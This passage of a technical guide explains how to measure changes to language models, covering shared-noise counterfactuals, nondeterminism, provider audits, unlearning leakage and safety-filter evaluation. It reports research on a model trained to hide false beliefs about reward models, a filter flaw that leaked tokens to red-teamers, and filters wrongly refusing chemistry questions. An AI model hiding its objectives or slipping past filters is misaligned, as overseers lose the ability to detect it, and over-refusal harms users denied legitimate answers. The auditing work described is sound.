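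Because the inferred noise reproduces the original text exactly when the model is unchanged, random variation in sampling can't explain these distances. But the distances don't measure how much the meaning changed. After instruction tuning, a biography that had described an Egyptian weightlifter described a squash player instead. Another had described an academic as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and after tuning it described him as a politician, so both versions were false. A change of wording could produce the same edit distance without altering any facts.

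The researchers also tested whether the Louvre edit changed the texts it was meant to change. They collected 75 texts in which the original GPT2-XL placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the counterfactuals, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. With so few texts, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

The 45.4% may also overstate how often the edited model writes Paris. The researchers selected texts in which the original model wrote Paris, so the inferred noise tends to favour that word. This makes little difference if the original model was almost certain to write Paris. But if it wrote Paris only 60% of the time, a 45.4% survival rate could mean that the edited model would write Paris in as few as 27% of newly sampled texts.

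Even the successful counterfactuals changed more than the city. In one original text, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308. In its counterfactual, Pope Hadrian was involved in establishing it in Rome in 1108. The new founder could be a side effect of the edit to the model, or the model could have written what usually follows "Rome". A tester could distinguish these explanations by replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in the original text and letting the unedited model continue with the same noise. If the pope appears again, the word "Rome" is enough to explain the change of founder.

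A targeted intervention can therefore leave much of its target unchanged and still change unrelated text, which is another reason to report results separately for prompts about the target.

### Reaching a conclusion with fewer answers

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used shared noise to compare models' scores. Pairing doesn't change the average score of either model, so the expected difference between them stays the same. It changes how much the measured difference varies from sample to sample:

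variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance

If the models tend to succeed and fail together when they share noise, the covariance is positive and pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference. The number of answers needed for a given precision is proportional to that variance, so pairing requires fewer answers.

Suppose a single token determines whether the system grants a refund, and the intervention lowers the refund rate from 70% to 66%. With separate noise, the two systems disagree in 43.6% of pairs. With shared noise, they disagree in 4%, always in the same direction. The variance of the difference falls from 0.434 to 0.038, so the tester needs about an eleventh as many pairs. But if the tester can see the token's probability, they don't need to sample. Pairing is more useful for longer answers, where nobody can calculate the rates exactly,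 but the savings there are smaller.

In the main experiment, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters answered MMLU's college computer science questions with only the letter of the option they chose. Estimating the difference in accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points took 40% fewer samples with shared noise than with separate noise. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models and was close to zero for very different models, because their scores were hardly correlated. It should be largest when comparing fine-tuned or filtered versions of one model, unless the intervention changes the answers a lot.

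Pairing can also change which model appears best. Many evaluations show a judge answers from two models and count how often each model wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, where each prompt has one preferred answer and one worse one. If the two models being compared give the same answer, neither wins.

| Model | Preferred answer on prompt 1 | Preferred answer on prompt 2 | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
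|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model C ranks first with separate noise, and model A ranks first with shared noise. The shared-noise ranking is more sensible here because model A gives the preferred answer most often on average, 70% of the time against 69.5% for C and 69% for B. Separate noise adds many wins by chance on prompt 1, where every model is close to evenly split. In this two-answer setting, wins minus losses is the same with separate or shared noise, so a tester comparing one baseline with one changed system can avoid the problem by reporting that difference.

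The same thing happened with real answers. Six versions of Llama each answered 500 questions from users of a public chatbot site ten times, and GPT-4o judged the pairs. With separate noise, the original 8-billion-parameter model won 38.6% of its comparisons and its 8-bit compressed version won 38.3%, too close to tell apart. With shared noise, they won 36.7% and 35.6%, and only the original ranked first. Pairing revealed an effect of compression that the same number of unpaired answers had not. Only one model judged the answers, so this doesn't establish that users would notice the difference.

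### After the two answers split

Shared noise keeps two answers aligned only while their texts match. After the first token that differs, the systems sample from different distributions. An extra word in one answer also shifts every later position, so the noise used to sample a verb in one answer may be used to sample a noun in the other.

With paired answers, a harmless change can appear to alter decisions. Suppose an intervention sometimes changes the greeting from "Thanks" to "Hello" but leaves the refund rate at 70%. Once two replies have split at the greeting, they may disagree about the refund almost as often as two independent replies, which disagree 42% of the time. The intervention caused each of those disagreements, but across many pairs the gained and lost refunds cancel out. The tester should therefore use pairs to estimate the net change. To find out whether the different word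 matters, the tester should resample the rest of the reply from the split, as in a token-replacement test.

The share of answers that change also depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. Inverse sampling, another common method, lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with each token's length equal to its probability, and picks the token where a single random number falls. In the refund example, the intervention lowered the probability of lookup from 0.65 to 0.60 and raised those of escalation from 0.21 to 0.24 and clarification from 0.14 to 0.16.

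| Method | Lookup becomes escalation | Lookup becomes clarification | Escalation becomes clarification | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Inverse sampling, in the order lookup, escalation, clarification | 5% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Inverse sampling, in the order escalation, lookup, clarification | 3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |

With the first ordering, 2% of customers lose their escalation even though the intervention made escalation more likely. Reordering the list prevents this without changing either system's probabilities.

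Testers can't tell from output data which counterfactual is right, because all three methods produce the same mix of answers. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a sampler adds independent noise from one common distribution to each logit and takes the highest total, the noise must be Gumbel. They acknowledge that methods that work differently can also be counterfactually stable. A tester who reports that an intervention "would have changed 5% of answers" should therefore name the sampler. The difference in refund rates doesn't depend on the method.

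### When the same seed gives different text

Two runs with the same model, prompt and seed can still produce different text. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Language models add up long lists of numbers at every step. If the order of addition differs between runs, the tiny differences in the totals can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

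In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test without random sampling. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

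Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences between repeated runs mainly to batch size, which affects the order in which the software adds numbers. Many engineers had blamed processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Users can't control how many other people send requests at the same moment, but the calculation is repeatable for a given batch. Wu and Xu also found that each of their nine software set-ups reproduced its own logits exactly when they reran 25 prompts.

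Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the key operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change made generation slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds for standard vLLM. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, another serving program.

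In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how numerical precision affects models' answers. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor (GPU) type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to the MATH500 problems differed between at least two set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, 2.2% did.

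The same reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 BF16 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, neither varied. AIME has only 30 problems, so that standard deviation amounts to fewer than three answers. On the 500 problems of MATH500, it was about one point. Numerical noise can change most of the texts while changing the average score only slightly.

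Yuan and colleagues also found that scores varied between set-ups under random sampling. One model's AIME score, averaged over 16 runs, varied by 1.7 points. They attribute these differences largely to limited precision. But once rounding has changed one token, the rest of the answer is in effect a new random draw, and new draws alone could produce a spread of up to 2.3 points over 480 attempts. The result shows that rounding can break the pairing between runs with the same seed, but it isn't evidence that one set-up is better at maths.

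In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four sets of problems and found the same problem across three types of GPU. In BF16, greedy decoding produced different text on at least two of the GPU types for between 31% and 100% of problems, with a median of about 85%. On a single type of GPU, changing the make-up of batches altered up to 25% of texts.

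They explain these figures by comparing the gap between the top two logits with how much the hardware changes it. Switching GPU type in BF16 typically changed the gap by 0.063, and about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1. A 1,000-token answer would have about ten such positions, and a change in the top token at one of them is enough to make the texts diverge. Storing the model in 16 bits but calculating in 32, a method Yuan and colleagues had proposed, reduced the share of affected problems to 0.51% or less. When Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of addition in the model's main calculations, only one problem in the whole experiment was still affected, and its final answer was the same on every GPU.

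Another false alarm came from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so runs on different days used different prompts. The change of date alone made as many as 37.6% of problems appear to differ between GPUs. A tester should save the exact tokens sent to each system and check that they match.

A paired test therefore needs a noise floor too. The tester runs the baseline twice with the same seed, on the same hardware and under the same server load as the test, and counts how often the answers differ. If the baseline runs on one type of GPU and the changed system on another, the tester can't separate the effect of the hardware from that of the intervention.

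### Checking a provider's output against a seed

DiFR, published in November 2025, uses shared noise to check whether a provider ran the model it claimed to run, even though exact reproduction is rarely possible. The verifier needs the prompt, the provider's answer, the seed and a trusted copy of the model. It runs this copy over the whole answer in one pass, recreates the noise from the seed, and works out which token the copy would have generated at each position.

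A position scores zero if the tokens match, and otherwise scores the gap between the two tokens' totals. In the third row of the earlier noise table, a provider using the changed system would write "worn", while the trusted baseline gives totals of 0.78 for "faulty" and 0.67 for "worn", so the score is 0.11. Rounding usually causes rare, small gaps, while a different model or sampling rule causes larger or more frequent ones. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with scores from runs known to be honest.

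Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens from each set-up. More than 98% of honest providers' tokens matched the verifier's. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from an honest provider's model. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

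Variation among honest runs limits how small a change the method can detect. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B using the average score when the provider and verifier had matching hardware and software, but not when they pooled runs from different GPUs. For the same model, one supposedly honest program differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit memory did. Someone has to decide whether such a difference counts as acceptable noise.

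Providers don't always reveal their seeds. For a model with public weights, a customer can avoid needing the seed by requesting greedy answers, which use no noise. Otherwise, the verifier can measure the probability the trusted model assigns to the provider's tokens, but this can take five to ten times as many samples to detect compression. A provider can also defeat that check by adjusting the temperature until the average probability looks right.

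DiFR scores the provider's text by teacher forcing, so it can detect that a system was altered but doesn't show whether the user's answer changed in substance. When the alteration is small, more than 95% of tokens often still match. To see what the user would otherwise have received, the verifier has to generate an answer from the trusted model with the same seed, then compare the two answers by the criterion fixed before the test.

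## Comparing two sets of answers statistically

A tester who has labelled the answers from both systems still has to work out whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses 2% of requests, and the tester wants to know whether a new filter raises that to 3%. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the change if it is real. If each system answers its own set of prompts, the number of answers needed from each is:

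n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 7.85 is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The number of answers needed grows quickly as the change gets smaller. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% would take about 13,800 answers per system.

Giving both systems the same prompts, preferably with the same random numbers, can reduce the number. Suppose 1.4% of pairs change from an answer to a refusal and 0.4% change the other way, which again takes the refusal rate from 2% to 3%. With g for the first share and l for the second, the number of pairs needed is:

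n = 7.85 × [g + l − (g − l)²] / (g − l)² = 7.85 × 0.0179 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400

That is 2,800 answers in total instead of 7,600. If the two systems' refusals were unrelated, about 2.9% of pairs would change one way and 1.9% the other, and the tester would need 3,800 pairs. A pilot run of a few hundred pairs gives a rough idea of which case applies.

The usual test for such pairs is McNemar's test. Here is a result from 1,400 pairs:

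| | Changed system refuses | Changed system answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline refuses** | 22 | 6 |
| **Baseline answers** | 20 | 1,352 |

The 1,374 pairs in which both systems did the same thing contain no information about the direction of change, so the test ignores them. If the filter had no net effect, each of the other 26 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

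(20 − 6)² / (20 + 6) ≈ 7.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With so few changed pairs, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is safer. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 has a probability of 0.9%. Treating the same 2,800 answers as unpaired would give 9%, and the tester would miss the change.

McNemar's test detects only a net change, because equal gains and losses cancel out. To check whether the intervention changes decisions in both directions, the tester has to compare the number of changed pairs with the noise floor. Testing many outcomes also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent outcomes, no real change and a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

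### Repeated answers to one prompt

These calculations assume that every answer, or pair of answers, comes from a different prompt. It is tempting to collect 3,800 answers by sampling 38 prompts 100 times each, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. A standard formula converts them into an equivalent number of independent answers:

effective number = number of answers / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ measures how alike answers to the same prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (always the same outcome). If ρ is 0.5, the 3,800 answers give as precise an estimate of the overall refusal rate as 75 independent answers would.

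Giving both systems the same prompts cancels out differences in how sensitive the prompts are, but not differences in how the intervention affects them. Suppose the filter doesn't change the answers to 37 of the 38 prompts, but makes the assistant refuse the last one 38 more times in 100. The overall refusal rate rises by one percentage point. If the tester treats the answers as independent, this difference is 2.8 times its standard error and looks conclusive, even though it comes from a single prompt. The tester doesn't know whether such prompts make up 3% of traffic or 0.1%.

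The remedy is to calculate the difference for each prompt and treat the prompts as the sample:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of prompts)

In this example, the result is one percentage point, the same size as the average difference, so the test finds no significant difference. Repeated sampling is still the right way to study one particular prompt. To learn about users in general, the tester should usually spend the budget on more prompts.

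### Showing that nothing important changed

Small tests often miss real differences between systems. With 500 answers per system, a tester would detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 3% only about 17% of the time. A provider that wanted to report "no significant change" could get that result fairly reliably by testing only a few answers.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester sets a margin, the largest change that would be acceptable, and then has to show that the true change lies inside it. Usually, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change and concludes that the systems are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% risk of error.

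The shop's margin for wrongful denials was half a percentage point. With n pairs, G new denials and L denials that disappeared, the interval is:

(G − L)/n ± 1.645 × √[G + L − (G − L)²/n] / n

| Pairs | New denials | Denials that disappeared | Net change in points (90% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 8 | 0.40 (−0.34 to 1.14) | Too few pairs to tell |
| 5,000 | 48 | 42 | 0.12 (−0.19 to 0.43) | Equivalent within the margin |
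| 50,000 | 500 | 400 | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) | A real change, but an acceptable one |
| 5,000 | 100 | 40 | 1.20 (0.81 to 1.59) | An unacceptable change |

The first two results are not significant by McNemar's test, but only the second supports releasing the filter. The third is highly significant but still acceptable. A team concerned only about extra denials could ignore the lower limit.

If 1.8% of pairs change but the true net change is zero, the shop needs about 6,200 pairs for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, and four times as many if it halves the margin.

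### Outcomes that never appeared

Some outcomes are too rare to compare in this way. Suppose a tester reads 3,000 answers and finds no case of dangerous advice. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 would contain no cases about 5% of the time. A rate of about 0.1% is therefore the upper 95% confidence limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 3,000 answers contains no dangerous ones, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers is about 0.1%, or 100 a month for a product that answers 100,000 requests a month. One dangerous answer in the sample raises the limit to about 0.16%. The Clopper–Pearson bound gives the limit for any number of dangerous answers. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) applies this bound to repeated answers from a language model, for one fixed prompt at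 a time. Three thousand safe answers to one question therefore provide almost no information about the answers to a different question.

Finding no cases of an outcome in either system doesn't show that their rates are equal. A tester would need about 23,500 answers per system for 80% power to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. It is usually better to test prompts that are more likely to produce the outcome.

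### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Research on unlearning shows how much a test can miss when it looks at only one answer per question. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private or dangerous information, while leaving the rest intact. Researchers have mostly checked whether it worked by asking each question once with greedy decoding.

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but when the team sampled repeatedly, it gave some correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%, though the true chance may be lower. They also found that three chat models gave toxic answers to harmful requests more often under random sampling than their greedy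 answers suggested.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that at least one of k answers reveals the removed fact. They sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated this chance as the share of all possible batches of k of those answers that contain at least one revealing answer. For example, if 4 of the 200 answers reveal the fact, about 15% of batches of eight contain at least one of them.

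One of the team's tests used a small Llama 3.2 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then had to forget 20 of those authors. The table shows the average chance that at least one answer reveals the fact. NPO, BLUR-NPO and RULE are unlearning methods, and the team developed RULE.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
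| After NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| After RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. The last row weakens that conclusion, because a model that was not trained on the 20 authors still produced 62.2% of the facts in 128 attempts. Most of NPO's 74.5% may therefore be lucky guesses. NPO scored 12 points higher than that model with 128 attempts and 4 points higher with one. In another of their examples, a model trained without the relevant article was asked which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. It gave the right answer, 669, in one of 64 attempts.

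The chance of a judge error also grows with the number of answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 128 harmless answers about 72% of the time. A low score also doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the answers. BLUR-NPO and RULE scored below the uninformed model, which suggests that they trained the model to avoid the correct answers, even as guesses.

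The table also shows that repeated answers are not independent. If every question had the same 20.6% chance of revealing its fact after NPO, eight attempts at each question would reveal 84% of the facts. The actual figure was 47.6%, because some questions revealed their facts often and others rarely did.

The right number of attempts depends on who might ask. An ordinary user reads one answer, while someone trying to extract a secret can ask 128 times. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that random sampling recovered more memorised training text than greedy decoding after 3 to 81 attempts per passage. Decoding settings also matter, since Reisizadeh and colleagues found that extra attempts revealed little more when temperature and top-p were both 0.2.

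Repeating a question doesn't show how a model answers when the question is reworded. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tests of unlearning miss knowledge that resurfaces when the question is paraphrased or indirect. The tests also cover too few unrelated facts to detect when a model has forgotten more than it should.

### Testing for any difference in the text

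Every test so far needs a chosen outcome, but sometimes the tester wants to know whether anything at all has changed. Comparing how often each complete text appears doesn't work for long answers, because two samples may share no text even when they come from the same system.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure similarity instead. They ask whether answers from the same system resemble each other more than answers from different systems do. The function that scores the similarity of two texts is called a kernel, and the resulting distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

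MMD = average similarity within system 1 + average similarity within system 2 − 2 × average similarity between them

The MMD for the refund assistant's first token can be calculated by hand. The baseline's probabilities were 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14, and the changed system's were 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. If similarity is 1 for matching tokens and 0 otherwise, two draws from the baseline match 48.62% of the time, two from the changed system 44.32%, and one from each 46.28%. The MMD is 0.4862 + 0.4432 − 2 × 0.4628 = 0.0038. For longer answers, the most effective kernel that Gao and colleagues tried counts the positions at which two texts have the same token.

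To judge whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the labels that show which system wrote each answer, keeping the shuffling within each prompt, and recalculate the MMD each time. The difference is statistically significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffled MMDs are at least as large as the real one.

Gao and colleagues asked five Llama and Mistral models to continue passages from Wikipedia. They used 25 prompts and collected an average of ten answers to each, with up to 50 tokens per answer. With these 250 answers per system, the test detected compressed and watermarked versions with a median power of 77.4%, but it was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions. It also detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

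Counting matches position by position can miss changes in which words appear together. Suppose the baseline writes "refund approved" half the time and "exchange denied" half the time, and the changed system writes "refund denied" and "exchange approved", each half the time. Each word is as common as before at each position, so the MMD is zero, even though the answers about refunds have all changed from approvals to denials.

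In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a test that requires a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the service and 100 from the copy, then scores how predictable each answer is, based on where each token stood in the copy's ranking of possible next tokens. If the service runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the copy's 100 scores. Over many prompts, too many unusually predictable or unpredictable answers from the service indicate a difference.

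Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 requests to the service for each. They requested ten answers to each of ten prompts for the kernel test, and one answer to each of 100 prompts for the rank-based test. They varied the share of requests that a different model secretly answered, from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range.

| Substitute model | Rank-based test | Kernel test |
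|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test could detect the 8-bit Gemma, since a test that flagged honest services 5% of the time would score 0.05 even if it couldn't detect any change. The rank-based test did better on most of the 4-bit versions, but it also used 10,000 answers from the local copy. Because it reduces each answer to one number, it can't detect an approval being exchanged for a denial when the two are equally predictable.

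The kernel test doesn't require access to a model's weights, so it is the more useful of the two for a closed product. A tester can use it to compare this month's answers with last month's.

### What an outsider can establish

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They counted a service as different only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's model, and eleven services met that criterion. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and their answers were noticeably less varied than the original model's. Measured by MMD, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

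Monitoring has become much cheaper since then. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the output alternates between these tokens, but a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make it settle on one. To find such prompts, the tester sends random short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The tester then samples five of them 50 times each for reference, and each later check takes only three samples per prompt.

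On altered copies of nine open models, this method scored 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks at that level would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best alternative that used only output text was a version of the kernel test. It scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The new method often detected even a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, according to the company's public change log. The method can't be used on every service because it needs a temperature close to zero and a visible first token, and some reasoning models hide the start of their output.

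Honest services also differ from one another because they use different hardware and software. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to tolerate these differences. The test kept false alarms within the permitted rate on all 26 honest services tried, and it detected a provider that sent 10% of traffic to a different model after a few hundred requests. Karvonen and colleagues' method gives a stricter check if the provider shares its random seed.

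Even without token probabilities, an outsider can show that a service's answers to certain prompts differ from a reference. The test won't show whether the cause is new weights, a hidden instruction, a different sampling rule or new hardware. For a closed model, the only reference may be the service's own earlier answers, in which case an outsider can't measure the effect of a filter that was there from the start.

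Rare interventions are easy to miss. If a safeguard acts on 0.03% of traffic, or about one in 3,000 requests, a sample of 3,000 ordinary requests has a 41% chance of containing no affected request. An outsider therefore has to guess which topics trigger the safeguard and test those.

A detected difference may not matter to users. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the kernel test flagged it every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the detection rate to 21%. Gao and colleagues found that MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between two services' scores on coding problems. Some services that produced very different texts were about equally bad at the task.

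With enough samples, these tests will detect any difference their measure can register, however small. A positive result is therefore a reason to test whether an outcome that matters has also changed.

### Finding changes nobody thought to test for

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that no one has listed as outcomes. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such changes by comparing the logits of a model before and after fine-tuning. Their simplest version has four steps:

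1. Run both models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web pages.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists.
4. Read the 100 most frequent tokens as clues to what the model learned.

Fine-tuning seems to leave traces even in unrelated text. A model that had learned false facts about baking cakes had higher logits for words about baking and professional technique. Another had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and the method's list of tokens for it included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". The method found more relevant tokens than an earlier method based on internal activations, including when the researchers diluted the training data with twice as much ordinary text.

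The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained it to act on 52 false beliefs about which answers get high scores from reward models (the models that score answers during training), and then to hide those beliefs. One belief was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. In an earlier exercise with the same set of beliefs, not every team of human investigators succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The tokens varied with the text used. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish, and maths problems produced "odds".

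"Related to" is a lenient standard, though. Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An investigator without the list would see "aluminum" and "atomic" among digits and words such as "for" and "with", and would have to guess that the model tends to add atomic numbers to its answers.

The candidates also need checking in free generation, because a large rise in a token's logit may never affect an answer. Raising a logit by 5 multiplies a very unlikely token's probability by about 148, but a token that started at one in a billion is still far too unlikely for a user to see. Some candidates are probably also by-products of training. Adding ordinary web text to the training data often raised the logits of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest this may come from the language of the web or from weakening the model's earlier training against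 such words.

To check "chocolate", a tester could ask both models for the same several hundred recipes in which chocolate would be out of place, count how many include it, and apply McNemar's test. The prompts should be new, and the significance threshold should account for the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.05%.

The tester also has to think about what a candidate word might mean, because the listed words may not be the ones that change. In one experiment, a model had learned to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word, "smile", even when a user guessed it. Diff Mining listed "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis". Counting those words in the model's answers could miss the real change, which was the avoidance of "smile".

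## Measuring filters that block, replace or reroute answers

A filter on whole answers is easier to measure than fine-tuning in one respect, because users get exactly what the unfiltered system wrote unless the filter acts. The provider therefore only has to study the answers that the filter would change, and it can find them without affecting any users.

### Running the filter silently

Engineers call this a shadow deployment. It has four steps:

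1. Let the unfiltered system write a draft answer to each request, and deliver the draft as usual.
2. Run the filter on the request and the draft, and record whether it would have acted and at which token.
3. For each flagged draft, produce what the user would have received instead, such as a stock refusal, a draft that breaks off halfway, or another model's answer.
4. Compare the two by the criterion fixed beforehand.

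If the unfiltered drafts are too dangerous to deliver, the provider can leave its old filter on and run the new one alongside it without changing the answers users receive. The result then measures how the new filter's effect differs from the old one's.

Suppose the shop wants to stop its assistant from explaining how to open a lithium battery. A silent run on 100,000 drafts flags 500 of them, or 0.5%. In 300 of those, the assistant had already declined to explain, so the filter would only have replaced one refusal with another. Blocking the other 200 would change the substance of at most 0.2% of answers. The figure could be lower, because some of those 200 drafts may have said little more than "take it to a repair shop".

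The shop has to label only 500 drafts to learn this. If it instead compared refusal rates in two separate samples, it would need to label about 81,000 answers from each system to detect a rise from 2% to 2.2%.

The 0.2% limit assumes that the filter blocks answers. If it sends flagged requests to another model instead, that model may answer some of the 300 requests the assistant had declined, so up to 0.5% of answers could change. The tester should then also generate a second draft from the original model for each flagged request, to give the comparison a noise floor.

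Many filters act while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical weapons. After every token, the filter estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so the tester has to compare the full draft with a fragment. The actual cut-off may also differ from the one recorded in the filter's log. During one of the team's security tests, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. A provider should therefore check what reaches the screen once the filter is live.

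A silent run also becomes less realistic after the first flag in a conversation, because the user reads the unfiltered answer and carries on when an active filter might have led them to rephrase the question or give up. The tester should rely mainly on the first flag in each conversation and use a randomised test with live users to find out how people react to a block.

### Responses, sessions and people

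A filter that blocks only 0.1% of responses can still affect many frequent users. If blocks occur independently, the chance of at least one in a session of 20 responses is 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%. Someone who has 30 such sessions a month has a 45% chance of having at least one response blocked.

Blocks usually cluster, because a person who asks one question about a sensitive subject tends to ask several. If 0.1% of responses are blocked, 1,000 sessions of 20 responses each will contain 20 blocks. These affect 2% of sessions if each block falls in a different session, and 0.1% if they all fall in the same one. The provider can't calculate the share of sessions affected from the rate per response, so it has to count both.

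The choice of requests matters even more. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. But on two sets of chemistry questions, their false-positive rates were 1.5% and 26%. If questions like those in the second set made up 1% of traffic, wrongly blocking 26% of them would add only 0.26 points to the overall refusal rate, even though a chemist could find the product nearly unusable.

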